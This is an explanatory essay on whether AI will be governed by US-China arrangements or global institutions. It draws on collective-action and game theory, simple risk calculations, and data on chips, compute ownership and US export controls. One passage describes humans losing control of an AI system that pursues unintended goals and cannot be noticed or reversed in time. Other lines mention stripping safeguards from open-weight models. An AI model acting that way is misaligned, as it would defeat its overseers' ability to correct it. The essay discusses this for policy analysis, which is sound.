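# Will AI be governed by great-power agreements or by global institutions?

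## The question and the terms it turns on

The international governance of artificial intelligence (AI) consists of the rules, pledges and organisations states use to try to keep AI from doing serious harm across borders. Governments disagree about who should make those rules. On 19 November 2026, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, China, President Donald Trump said the United States would reject any "globalist regulation" of the most advanced AI, according to ABC News's *Trump teases meeting with Putin and Xi, rejects AI regulation* (2026). When they met that day, President Xi Jinping told him that their countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

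The leading AI powers, above all the United States and China, could make a deal that everyone else has to accept. Alternatively, global institutions could bind nearly every country. Which outcome is more likely, and which would do more good, depends heavily on how many states, companies and individuals hold advanced AI, because two governments can restrain only what they control.

### The forms that rules can take

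Bilateral arms control is an agreement between two rival states to limit or regulate a dangerous capability that both have. In the 2010 New START treaty, the United States and Russia each agreed to deploy no more than 1,550 strategic nuclear warheads. Such an agreement needs only two signatures, and each party can punish the other's cheating by cheating too. It can also lapse. New START expired in February 2026, leaving the two largest nuclear arsenals without caps for the first time in more than half a century (AJC, *The latest US China summit ends with Xi and Trump claiming progress*, 2026).

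Deterrence still restrains Washington and Moscow. Each has an estimated 5,000 warheads or more, and neither needs a treaty to know what the other would do after an attack. Deterrence can keep order without any agreement, as long as each side can see what the other has done, identify who did it and retaliate. Nuclear missiles meet those conditions fairly well. It is much less clear that AI does, because a cyberattack may be untraceable and it is hard to tell from outside a data centre what kind of model its machines are training. The term "great-power arrangement" covers the rules and understandings that the leading AI powers set among themselves, whether by treaty, informal pledge or mutual deterrence.

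A club is an agreement among a limited group of states that may reward members and penalise outsiders. The Financial Action Task Force, for example, which the G7 group of rich countries set up in 1989 to fight money laundering, has about forty members. It influences banking law well beyond them, because the members publish lists of countries with weak controls, and banks become wary of doing business there.

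A global institution is a standing body or treaty open to all states. One example is the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which has 193 member states and employs inspectors who visit chemical plants and check that governments have destroyed their chemical weapons. The United Nations has two AI bodies, a scientific panel and a regular dialogue among governments, but neither can carry out inspections.

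The terms "global" and "great-power" describe which states a rule covers and do not indicate how binding it is. APEC's 21 member economies include both the United States and China, but the forum runs on voluntary commitments and consensus. IANS noted in *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) that leaders' remarks at APEC meetings do not by themselves make an agreement. A pledge between two presidents can be just as non-binding.

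States can combine these forms. For decades they used all of them to manage nuclear weapons: deterrence between Washington and Moscow, treaties that capped the two arsenals, a group of exporters that restricts sales of nuclear equipment, and a global inspectorate, the International Atomic Energy Agency.

Turbov (2026), in *Beyond the AI arms race*, argues that a similar layering is already happening in AI, and that people who think only of a race between America and China miss it. His project at the University of Cambridge analysed 1,041 policy documents produced over a decade by international bodies, including the UN, NATO, the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). The bodies were converging on what governance should achieve, such as accountable algorithms, data protection and cooperation on security, although the researchers had expected a split along geopolitical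 lines. They differed on the means. On transparency, for example, APEC's members rely on officials who must authorise AI-assisted decisions, while ASEAN wants citizens to know when AI affects a decision about them. Turbov thinks this patchwork is sturdier than a grand bargain, because a dispute that blocks one forum leaves the others open.

The finding is useful, but it covers only the priorities that officials wrote down. Governments give up little by agreeing that algorithms should be accountable. Their agreement on that is poor evidence that they will also agree to stop the training of a dangerous model, which could mean giving up a great deal.

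### Prediction and need

Arguments about AI governance often mix two questions: who will set the rules, and what would reduce the danger. Predicting who will set the rules requires evidence about power and interests, such as what leaders say, what their legislatures would ratify, and what they did about earlier technologies. Judging what is needed to reduce the danger requires evidence about who could cause it, by what means, and whom a rule would have to constrain.

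Trump's speech makes a strict global treaty less likely while he is in office, but it has no bearing on whether the world can do without one. His position is also unclear, because news organisations reported his key adjective differently. CBS News, in *Trump and Xi speak at APEC summit ahead of rare joint meeting* (2026), and ABC News have "globalist". The Bloomberg report published by Business Standard as *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) and IANS have "robust". If Trump objects to globalist rules, he might still sign a strict agreement with Beijing, but if he objects to robust rules, he would presumably dislike that too. ABC News adds that he has repeatedly rejected official regulation of the most advanced models, arguing that existing American law goes far enough. That fits "robust" better, and it means that the right prediction may be neither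 a great-power deal nor a global institution, at least for some years.

People also make this mistake in reverse. Showing that a danger requires nearly universal rules does not show that states will agree to them, as three decades of climate diplomacy suggest. Turbov makes both kinds of claim in one essay. He describes an architecture that governments are building, and he holds that it suits the threats "better than any bilateral arrangement". The documents support the first claim, but the second needs a separate argument. He argues briefly that capable AI will run on ordinary hardware and so reach groups that no pair of governments controls.

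The two questions are related. Governments act on the dangers they perceive, so an accident that frightened both Washington and Beijing could change the forecast within weeks. And even a well-designed scheme won't reduce any danger if nobody will join it.

### Models, chips and the companies that have them

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters. Developers set the parameters through training. They run the program on enormous amounts of text and other data, and an automatic procedure gradually adjusts the parameters until the outputs improve. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. A model that was at the frontier two years ago may look ordinary today, but it can still do everything it could do then, including any harm.

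Training and running a model takes compute, or processing power, which comes mostly from specialised chips in large data centres. Governments take an interest in compute because chips are physical objects, so officials can require a licence to make, ship or install them. Days before the Shenzhen summit, Business Standard reported, the US Commerce Department issued a licensing rule meant to keep Chinese companies from using American-designed chips in data centres in five other countries, including Singapore and Brazil.

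A trained model's parameters, also called weights, are stored in a file. A company can keep that file on its own servers and sell access to the model, which lets it watch for abuse, refuse requests and cut off customers. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the file, so anyone with enough hardware can download the model, run it and alter it, including by removing its safeguards. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its R1 model this way in January 2025. Once thousands of people have copied the file, a government can't withdraw the model by ordering the company to shut down a service, as it could if the file had stayed on the company's servers.

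A state-linked firm is a company whose AI work its government can direct, restrict or gain access to, by ownership, law, contract or pressure. This includes a privately owned American company that needs a licence to export. A deal between two governments constrains a company only if at least one of them has this kind of power over it. The government doesn't necessarily give all the orders, and a state-linked firm can also influence government policy. Jensen Huang, until recently the chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, had an outsized role in shaping the White House's approach to China and AI, according to Business Standard.

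In late 2026 a handful of American companies build the strongest models, and which of them leads depends on the test:

- Google holds the top three places in a ranking by Arena, a website where users compare models' answers without knowing which model wrote them. Meta comes fourth and Anthropic seventh, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese report on the week of 16 to 22 November.
- Artificial Analysis, in *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, puts that Anthropic model first of 74 on its index of intelligence.
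- Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, place OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark of 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, biology and law.
- Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that those two models top the capabilities index of the research group Epoch AI, though neither met Epoch's standard for an employee when it tried them on its own work.

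The best Chinese model in Arena's ranking, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, came 22nd, ahead of models from Alibaba and Zhipu. It scored 1,488, close to the 1,527 of Google's leading model. Arena uses the Elo scale, as chess does, on which a model with a lead of *d* points has an expected share of wins of 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)). With its 39-point lead, Google's model would be expected to beat Kimi K3 about 56 times in 100. The scores come from users' votes, which IT之家 cautions reflect preferences and not absolute ability, so the gap in dangerous skills could be a good deal wider than the gap in popularity. The public rankings also leave out any model that a company keeps for its own use.

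### Four dangers

Military escalation is the danger that AI turns a crisis between armed states into a war, or a small war into a large one. Software might misread a radar track, or commanders might hand decisions to machines for fear that the other side's machines are faster. Since the danger lies mainly with states that have serious armed forces, two presidents can help reduce it by themselves. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said after Shenzhen that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

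Misuse by small groups is a different problem. The worry is that AI lets a gang or a terrorist cell carry out cyberattacks, or make biological weapons, that once took a trained team or a state's resources. According to China's account of talks in September 2026, described in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026), Xi told Trump that their countries could jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI. They can to the extent that they keep control of the tools, but an agreement between them does little to stop a gang that has already downloaded what it needs.

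Humans could lose control of AI without anyone meaning harm. A system might pursue goals its developers never intended, in ways that people cannot notice or reverse in time. One careless developer would be enough to cause this, and the damage could spread to other countries. Researchers disagree about how likely this is, and they cannot say how capable a system would have to be. Only a few companies need watching if the danger is limited to frontier models, but far more do if models two years behind the frontier could also escape human control.

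Another danger is domination by whoever leads in AI, whether a state, a company or a few people in charge of either. Concentrating AI in fewer hands makes this danger worse, though it tends to make misuse easier to contain. A policy that keeps advanced AI away from terrorists also keeps it away from most of the world's governments, and those of Indonesia or Kenya might see a deal between the United States and China as two powers dividing the spoils. In Turbov's account, ASEAN's members develop their own cybersecurity capabilities because a country whose critical infrastructure depends entirely on one power's AI gives that power leverage over its choices. He notes that the African Union asked in 2024 for global AI governance to "reflect the perspectives of the Global South".

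### The hypothesis

The hypothesis to test is that concentration favours great-power deals and diffusion favours global institutions. Concentration is the condition in which few firms and states can build or run the most capable AI. Diffusion is the spread of a given AI capability to more states, firms and individuals. If a few state-linked firms in two countries hold all the dangerous AI, the two governments can restrain nearly all of it and have only each other to persuade. But a deal between two governments leaves out most of the dangerous AI when hundreds of actors in dozens of countries hold it.

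Either half of the hypothesis could be wrong. Two leaders who share a near-monopoly may prefer to race or to trust in deterrence, and sign nothing. Diffusion may increase the need for global rules while making them harder to get, since more parties have to agree and inspectors have more places to visit. The hypothesis would then be right that global rules are needed but wrong to predict them. Turbov accepts that no bilateral arrangement can govern widely held AI. He would rely on many overlapping forums rather than one strong global body, because he thinks no single institution has the authority or the capability to govern AI alone.

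AI is never simply concentrated or diffuse, because there is a capability lag between when a capability first appears and when it becomes widely available. In any given month, a few companies hold the newest capabilities while many people hold those of earlier models. Washington and Beijing may therefore be able to strike a deal over the newest capabilities when they can no longer control the older ones. Policy partly determines how long the lag lasts, and the Commerce Department's chip rule is an attempt to lengthen it for China. If the two governments agreed to hold back dangerous models, and the agreement worked, they would help preserve the concentration that makes such agreements possible.

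## How the number of capable actors changes what an agreement can do

The idea that two states can reach agreements that twenty cannot comes from the theory of collective action, which economists and political scientists developed to explain why groups often fail to get what all their members want. Protection from an AI disaster is partly a collective good, because if one country pays to prevent a disaster that would have crossed borders, its neighbours are safer too, whether or not they helped. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) argues that AI safety may therefore get too little money by default.

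### Small groups and large ones

In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) rejected the common assumption that people who share an interest will act on it, since each would rather someone else paid. He showed that a member of a group still gains by paying the full cost of a shared good alone if *FV* > *C*, where *V* is the good's value to the whole group, *F* is the fraction of that value the member receives, and *C* is the cost. Suppose a safety measure is worth 100 in total and costs 20. If two equal states share the benefit, each gets 50 and would gain by paying for the measure alone. If twenty equal states share it, each gets only 5, so none would gain by paying alone.

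Even small groups tend to buy too little safety. A state that receives a quarter of the benefit stops spending when one more dollar would still bring the group four dollars' worth of safety. Unequal groups do somewhat better. If one of the twenty states gets 30 of the 100 in benefits, it will pay the full cost of 20 itself and the others will ride free. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small, and thought it could help explain why large countries carry a disproportionate share of the costs of NATO and the United Nations.

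AI fits this only in part. The United States and China may have the most to lose from a disaster, but they also have the most to give up by slowing down. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) quotes the legal scholar Simon Chesterman, who holds that those with the most leverage to regulate AI have the least interest in doing so. In Olson's terms, both *F* and *C* are large for the leaders, and we cannot predict from the formula which will outweigh the other.

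Larger groups also have more members who might contribute. Esteban and Ray, in *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox*, modelled groups that lobby against one another and found that, contrary to Olson's rule, the larger group is more effective if the burden on each member rises steeply enough with effort. This exception probably matters less for AI disasters, where states have no rival group to outdo and the difficulty is getting any of them to contribute at all.

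### The smallest agreement worth signing

One rich state can fund research alone, but restraint usually requires others to take part. Schelling (1973), in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, studied choices like that of a hockey player who would wear a helmet if everyone had to. In the case he examined most closely, each person does better by not holding back, whatever the others do, but everyone would be better off if all held back. He defined *k* as the smallest number who would gain by holding back together even if nobody else did. If *k* is 2, two great powers have a reason to sign an agreement even if no other state joins. If *k* equals the whole population, *n*, an agreement benefits its members only if every state joins.

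Newcomers may leave *k*, the smallest number of participants who can gain by cooperating when everyone else stays out, unchanged or raise it a great deal. If whalers want a lighthouse, they need enough contributors to spread the cost, and free riders do no harm because the light is just as bright for those who paid. If the whalers want to limit their catch, the number who stay outside the agreement matters. When enough outsiders keep whaling without limits, those who hold back won't benefit, however many of them there are.

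Schelling also described a harbour that clogs when more than 40 ships use it at once. If the members of a scheme each sail only a third of the time and there are 100 shipowners, 90 must join. Those members have 30 ships in the harbour at any moment, and the ten outsiders add ten more. With 120 owners, all 120 must join, so adding 20 owners raises the required membership by 30.

Research into how to control AI resembles the lighthouse, because a few governments could finance it whatever the rest did. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) argues that all nations and companies, even competitors, have an interest in collaborating on some of this research. A promise not to release models that could help someone make a biological weapon is closer to the whaling quota. American and Chinese restraint would achieve little if companies in ten other countries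 released such models. Those companies might even gain customers because of that restraint, just as a whaler outside the quota catches more when the others hold back.

### Whether cooperation needs a dominant state

In the 1970s some scholars applied Olson's point about large members to world politics. Their hegemonic stability theory held that cooperation depends on one dominant state, or hegemon, with enough at stake to provide order for everyone. The main examples were Britain in the late nineteenth century and the United States around 1950. The theory would imply that rules for AI will weaken as American dominance fades.

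Snidal (1985), in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, argued that this holds only in the special case where the issue is a public good and states other than the hegemon cannot act collectively. He used simple formal models to show that a hegemon's decline may lead to an outcome that is better for the group and more fairly distributed. Schelling's *k* offers a possible explanation. Several middling states may together be large enough to gain from cooperating, and each has more reason to contribute once none can count on a hegemon to provide the good. Hovi and Rasch (1986), in *Hegemonic Decline and the Possibility of International Cooperation*, thought Snidal's defence of his conclusion ill-founded but reached much the same conclusion with a different model.

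*Choosing How to Cooperate* (Stone, Slantchev and London, 2008) models a leading state that decides how much to demand of others, knowing that some will stay out if it demands too much. In the model, a very large leader builds institutions and forms a narrow coalition whose members contribute heavily, while a smaller leader gathers a broader coalition that makes shallow commitments. This complicates the hypothesis that concentrated power favours great-power deals and diffuse power favours global institutions. If the model is right, a dominant power is more likely to found a strong institution, though one with few members, and a world of more equal states would produce agreements that many states sign but that require little of them.

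### Which kind of cooperation each danger calls for

Scott Barrett, an economist, argued in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006) that some global public goods are much easier to supply than others, partly because countries' contributions combine in different ways. In his book *Why Cooperate?* (2007), Barrett sorted the goods into classes, four of which bear on AI. The examples below come from Anomaly's *Book Review* (2009) of it, except in the last case, where the example is New START:

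- A single best effort is a good that one state, or a few, can supply for everybody, such as a missile system to deflect an asteroid.
- A weakest-link good depends on whoever contributes least. Polio survives everywhere as a threat if one country fails to eliminate it.
- An aggregate effort depends on the total of what everyone does. Slowing climate change is one, and Monaco's emissions hardly affect it.
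- Mutual restraint means agreeing on what states ought not to do, as when Washington and Moscow agreed not to deploy more than a set number of warheads.

Preventing military escalation is mainly a matter of mutual restraint. Two rivals can agree to keep humans in charge of certain decisions and get most of the benefit themselves. Such an agreement works less well when a third country can start a war that draws them in, because each pair of armed rivals then needs its own understanding.

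Misuse by small groups can be a weakest-link problem, depending on the crime. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that one company's strong security gives limited protection if its competitors deploy vulnerable systems that criminals can exploit. For a biological weapon that could start a pandemic, a single leak might be enough. Harm from ordinary fraud and hacking adds up more gradually, so preventing it is an aggregate effort in which each source that a government closes does some good. Defence can also be a single best effort, since one laboratory that develops a vaccine, or one company that repairs a widely used program, protects people in every country that adopts the result.

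Loss of control is harder to classify. If one careless developer could lose control of a system and the harm would spread worldwide, safety depends on the weakest link. But discovering a reliable way to control such systems depends on the single best effort. Whether that discovery would solve the problem depends on how much developers would have to give up to use it. Anomaly makes a similar point about the ozone and climate treaties: the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer had fairly cheap substitutes, while low-emission energy was expensive at the time. If safe AI is nearly as cheap and capable as unsafe AI, most developers will probably adopt it. If it is much slower or weaker, each will be tempted to wait for the others to adopt it first, and governments will again have to negotiate restraint.

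Domination fits worst, because everyone is supposed to want a public good. A promise by the leading powers not to use AI to subjugate others would be mutual restraint, but a state that expects to dominate may not want it. Anomaly criticised Barrett on similar grounds for treating the protection of human rights as a global public good, when some people oppose particular rights. Cooperation itself can also be dangerous. Keohane (1982) noted in *The Demand for International Regimes* that states design some agreements, such as cartels, to impose costs on outsiders. A deal between two governments to keep advanced AI to themselves could be such an agreement.

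The classes also affect what a wide agreement should contain. In his chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods, Barrett doubted that a treaty is always the right instrument for a weakest-link good, because every state has to take part and states are free to stay out. Some countries may fail to do their part because they lack competent officials or secure computers, and signing a treaty will not give them either. Richer states might have to pay for both.

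### How much of the danger a deal covers

A small calculation makes the role of numbers more precise. Suppose that *n* actors are able to cause a disaster and that each has a probability *p* of doing so in any given year. A deal among *k* of them multiplies each member's risk by *r*, so that *r* = 0.1 makes a member ten times safer. A member then gets through the year without causing a disaster with probability 1 − *rp*, and an outsider with probability 1 − *p*. If what happens to one actor has no bearing on the others, we can multiply these probabilities together. The yearly risk of at least one disaster is

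1 − (1 − *rp*)^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*).

Nobody knows the true values of *p*, *r* and *k*, but *p* = 1%, *r* = 0.1 and *k* = 2 can serve as an illustration. If the two members are the only capable actors, their deal cuts the yearly risk from 2.0% to 0.2%. If there are twenty equally dangerous actors, the same deal cuts it only from 18.2% to 16.7%. Stricter terms would hardly help, because even removing all of the two members' risk would leave 16.5%. To halve the original 18.2%, the pair would have to bring in ten more members.

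If two of the twenty actors instead carry a risk of 5% each and the other eighteen carry 0.1% each, a deal between the two riskiest cuts the total risk from 11.4% to 2.8%, even though eighteen actors remain outside it, as before.

| Actors | Share of the danger outside a two-member deal | Yearly risk without the deal | Yearly risk with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 at 1% | none | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| 20 at 1% | 90% | 18.2% | 16.7% |
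| 2 at 5%, 18 at 0.1% | 15% | 11.4% | 2.8% |
| 2 at 5%, 18 at 1% | 64% | 24.7% | 17.4% |

How much a deal can do depends on the share of the danger that lies outside it, and the number of actors is a poor guide to that share. As long as the risks are small, a deal removes a fraction of the total danger roughly equal to (1 − *r*) times its members' share, where *r* is the fraction of the members' risk that remains under the deal. We therefore learn little from hearing that a twentieth country has trained a capable model until we know what the model could do and how carefully its developer handles it.

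The last row of the table shows what could happen if older capabilities spread. The two leaders are no more dangerous than in the row above, and they keep their agreement just as well. But the yearly risk from each of the eighteen others rises from 0.1% to 1%, which raises the risk that remains under the deal from 2.8% to 17.4%. A deal can therefore go from covering most of the danger to covering a minority of it while both leaders still comply. Even in the favourable case, a yearly risk of 2.8% amounts to roughly one chance in four over a decade.

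The formula assumes that the actors fail independently, but their failures could be linked. If all twenty ran copies of one model with the same hidden flaw, they would tend to fail at the same time. Disasters would then occur in fewer years than the formula implies, but could be much worse. The formula also gives each actor its own risk, which fits an accident at a careless laboratory better than a war, since a war takes at least two actors.

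More important for a great-power deal, the members' behaviour can change the outsiders' risk. In *Interdependent Security*, Heal and Kunreuther (2004) showed that when each agent's risk depends on everyone's choices, a small coalition can sometimes lead all the others to take precautions. Suppose that the outsiders' most dangerous systems are mostly copies of the leaders' models, so that a deal between the leaders halves the outsiders' risk as well. With twenty equal actors, the total risk then falls to 8.8%, about as far as it would if ten more actors joined. But outsiders might instead see the leaders' restraint as a chance to catch up, and take more risks. Much of the disagreement over what a deal between Washington and Beijing could achieve is about which of these effects to expect.

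### Why two states can keep a promise

The calculation assumes that members keep the deal, although each might gain by cheating. Game theorists describe that temptation with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to comply or cheat. If one cheats while the other complies, the cheater gets *T*, the temptation, and the other gets *S*, the "sucker's payoff". Each gets *R*, the reward, if both comply, and *P*, the punishment, if both cheat. The dilemma arises when *T* > *R* > *P* > *S*. In a single round, each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does, so both get *P* when they could have had *R*.

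*The Tragedy of Productivity* argues informally that frontier AI development has this structure, but cautions that the simple ordering establishes it only for two identical actors. With more than two, it doesn't follow that each actor does best by being reckless just because universal restraint is better than universal recklessness.

States meet more than once, which gives them a reason to comply. Let *δ*, the discount factor, be the weight that a government puts on next year's payoff relative to this year's. It lies between 0 and 1, and it is lower for leaders who are impatient or doubt that the relationship will last. Suppose that each side complies until the other cheats, and never complies again after that. Permanent compliance is worth *R* + *δR* + *δ*²*R* and so on, which adds up to *R*/(1 − *δ*). A side that cheats gets *T* this year and *P* in every later year, which adds up to *T*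 + *δP*/(1 − *δ*). Compliance is at least as good as cheating if

*δ* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

With *T* = 5, *R* = 3 and *P* = 1, the threshold is 0.5, which a moderately patient government would meet. If *T* rises to 21, because a year's secret progress might bring a large military advantage, the threshold becomes 0.9. If a government believes that the winner of an AI race could never be punished afterwards, the threat of punishment no longer deters it from cheating, and this kind of cooperation breaks down. So the possibility that AI could give one side a decisive lead is both a reason to make a deal and a reason it might fail.

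Slow detection weakens compliance too. If a cheat can collect *T* for *m* years before the other side notices, the condition becomes *δ*^*m* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*). With *δ* = 0.8 and a threshold of 0.5, the agreement survives if the other side discovers cheating within three years, but not if it takes four. Stone and colleagues treat institutions as investments that speed up the game by helping members spot violations, settle disputes and organise sanctions sooner.

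Threats to retaliate become less credible as an agreement gains members. Barrett's chapter in the International Task Force on Global Public Goods volume uses the example of the United States and Canada cleaning up the Great Lakes. If one resumes polluting, the other has good reason to do the same, so each can believe the other's threat. In a large agreement, members who punish one cheat by dropping their own restraint also hurt themselves and everyone who complied. They may prefer to tolerate the cheating, much as other countries went ahead with the Kyoto Protocol on climate change after the United States declined to join.

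Large agreements therefore need penalties that fall only on the offender. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, restricted trade with countries that did not join. Cutting off an offender's supply of advanced chips might serve the same purpose for AI, if the offender could not make its own.

### When a standing body becomes worth its cost

Someone also has to check that every state is complying. If the states all check each other, *n* states form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so two states form one pair and twenty form 190. A central inspectorate needs one relationship with each member, so twenty states require only twenty. For two states, the inspectorate is clumsier because it replaces one relationship with two. For three states, both arrangements need three relationships, and for four or more, mutual checking needs more than an inspectorate does.

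If setting up an inspectorate costs as much as twenty checking relationships, the two methods cost the same for eight states, and the inspectorate is cheaper for nine or more. Real costs vary far more, since some states are easier to watch than others. Allies may also share what they learn, but they cannot share everything, and a state may reasonably doubt evidence from a rival's spies.

Keohane made a more general argument about why states build regimes, meaning lasting frameworks of principles, rules and procedures, instead of making each agreement separately. He started from the economist Ronald Coase's result that independent parties can bargain their way to an efficient outcome if the law makes clear who is liable for harm, information is perfect and bargaining takes no effort or money. World politics meets none of these conditions, but regimes help by giving negotiators an established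 procedure and governments better information about each other. A regime is worth having when it saves more effort and money on individual agreements than the regime itself requires.

By that reasoning, the number of issues matters as well as the number of states. Keohane expected demand for regimes to rise as issues became more numerous and more closely linked. Washington and Beijing can agree on a single pledge about nuclear command at a summit. If they also wanted to coordinate on cyberattacks, dangerous biology and the testing of new models, each concession would affect the others, and the two might want a permanent commission even if no other state took part.

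States that can't build dangerous AI may also want inspectors. Suppose only two of twenty states can build it. Those two can monitor each other through a single relationship, but the other eighteen also have reason to want to know what both are doing. If each of the eighteen tried to monitor both states itself, that would add 36 relationships. An inspectorate could visit the two states and report to all twenty, if the two agreed to let it in.

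## What keeps advanced AI in a few hands

A deal between Washington and Beijing covers most of the danger only if American and Chinese companies build most of the dangerous AI. They do for the newest models, mainly because few companies can get enough chips and fewer can pay for them.

### The chip supply chain

Nvidia, Google and a few other companies, most of them American, design the leading AI chips but do not make them. TSMC, in Taiwan, prints the circuits on silicon wafers and joins the finished chips to stacks of fast memory, which come mostly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea. To print its densest circuits, TSMC needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes.

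China can't buy those machines. Its leading chipmaker, SMIC, fits about 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, compared with 224 million in the TSMC process that Nvidia's next chips will use, according to Epoch AI. Huawei, which designs China's best AI chips, is also short of memory. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia to make 5.9 million. Because Nvidia's chips are also far more powerful, Huawei's would provide less than 4% as much total computing power. With only Chinese-made memory, that share could stay around 1% through 2028.

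Huawei's chips compare better with Nvidia's when price is taken into account. If Huawei's best chip costs $20,000, as Epoch AI guesses, it offers as much memory bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia's chips, but less than a third as much arithmetic performance. Huawei's software is also less mature, so its chips probably perform worse in practice than their specifications suggest.

Countries other than the United States and China also control parts of this supply chain. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 Cairo Review essay opposing American policy, argues that Washington forced Japan and the Netherlands to join its controls. Some US senators want to compel such allies to match American restrictions, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

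### Who has the compute, and what it costs

At the end of 2025 Google owned computing power equal to about 5 million Nvidia H100 chips, a quarter of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies together owned just over 5%. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the combined share of Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle at 71%, up from 63% in early 2024.

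Epoch AI finds that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, counting by location instead of owner. Smuggling could explain much of the gap between China's 10% share by location and its 5% share by owner. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025, but the figure could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Counting the median amount would raise China's share by owner to about 8%.

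The companies that train the best models are not always the ones that own the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for December 2025:

| Developer | Compute in use (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
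| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Together they use about 6 million, a little under a third of the world's total. A government that wanted to stop a training run could therefore go to the company renting out the compute as well as the developer. But much of the world's compute is outside the leading labs, and its owners could rent it to someone else.

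Training costs are easy to understate. DeepSeek's often-quoted $5.6 million for its 2024 V3 model covered only the final training run, and developers spend heavily on experiments first. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. If it again splits its compute about evenly between serving customers and developing models, about $25 billion will go to development. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI, so they have much less to reinvest.

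### Expertise, secrecy and withheld models

People who know how to train frontier models are scarce too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Expertise moves when people change jobs, so it is harder to control than chips. It may also be getting less scarce. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's researchers have recently been doubling their use of AI coding agents roughly every month. Such agents could eventually substitute for expertise anywhere, but the companies that build the best ones get to use them first.

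Companies also protect their lead by keeping results secret. The Cairo Review essay warns that as development becomes more secretive, even American allies will find it harder to tell how far the leaders have got. Secrecy protects a lead less reliably than a chip shortage does, because a thief who copies a file or learns the key idea has most of what he needs.

A company can also finish a model and decline to sell it widely. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Mythos, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software. The restriction gives defenders time to repair their systems, but only until a competitor releases a similarly capable model. Anthropic also imposed it voluntarily and could reverse it.

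### American export controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China since October 2022, and it has moved the line several times. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since January, officials judge applications to sell chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200 case by case. Previously they presumed that they would refuse. The bureau, part of the Commerce Department, scores each chip by its total processing performance (TPP):

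TPP = trillions of operations per second × length in bits of the numbers used.

To qualify, a chip must score below 21,000. The H200 scores about 15,800. Nvidia's newer B300, which can do 13,500 trillion four-bit operations a second, would score 54,000. Exporters must also show that China will receive no more than half as many of the chips as American customers do, and that the exports will not delay any American order. Treasury Secretary Bessent said in November that the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy with a licence, AsiaOne reported.

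These limits applied to sales, so a Chinese company could rent a better chip in another country. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China, sold computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere. On 16 November 2026 the bureau moved to close this gap. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that suppliers now need a licence for any data centre in the world that serves Chinese companies, above a threshold of 12 million units of TPP. That threshold equals about 760 H200s, which is tiny compared with the compute in the table above.

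Under the same rule, exporters need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. American companies are exempt if they file monthly reports. Data centres and exporters must also find out who owns or controls their customers (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

### Whether the controls help or hinder a deal

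If export controls work, they keep the number of frontier developers small, which preserves the conditions for a great-power arrangement. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, argues for keeping the controls because Huawei can't catch up with Nvidia. *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China*, published in 2025 by the American think tank IFP, goes further and recommends barring exports to China of the older lithography machines that SMIC still relies on. It also recommends enforcing the limits on memory more tightly.

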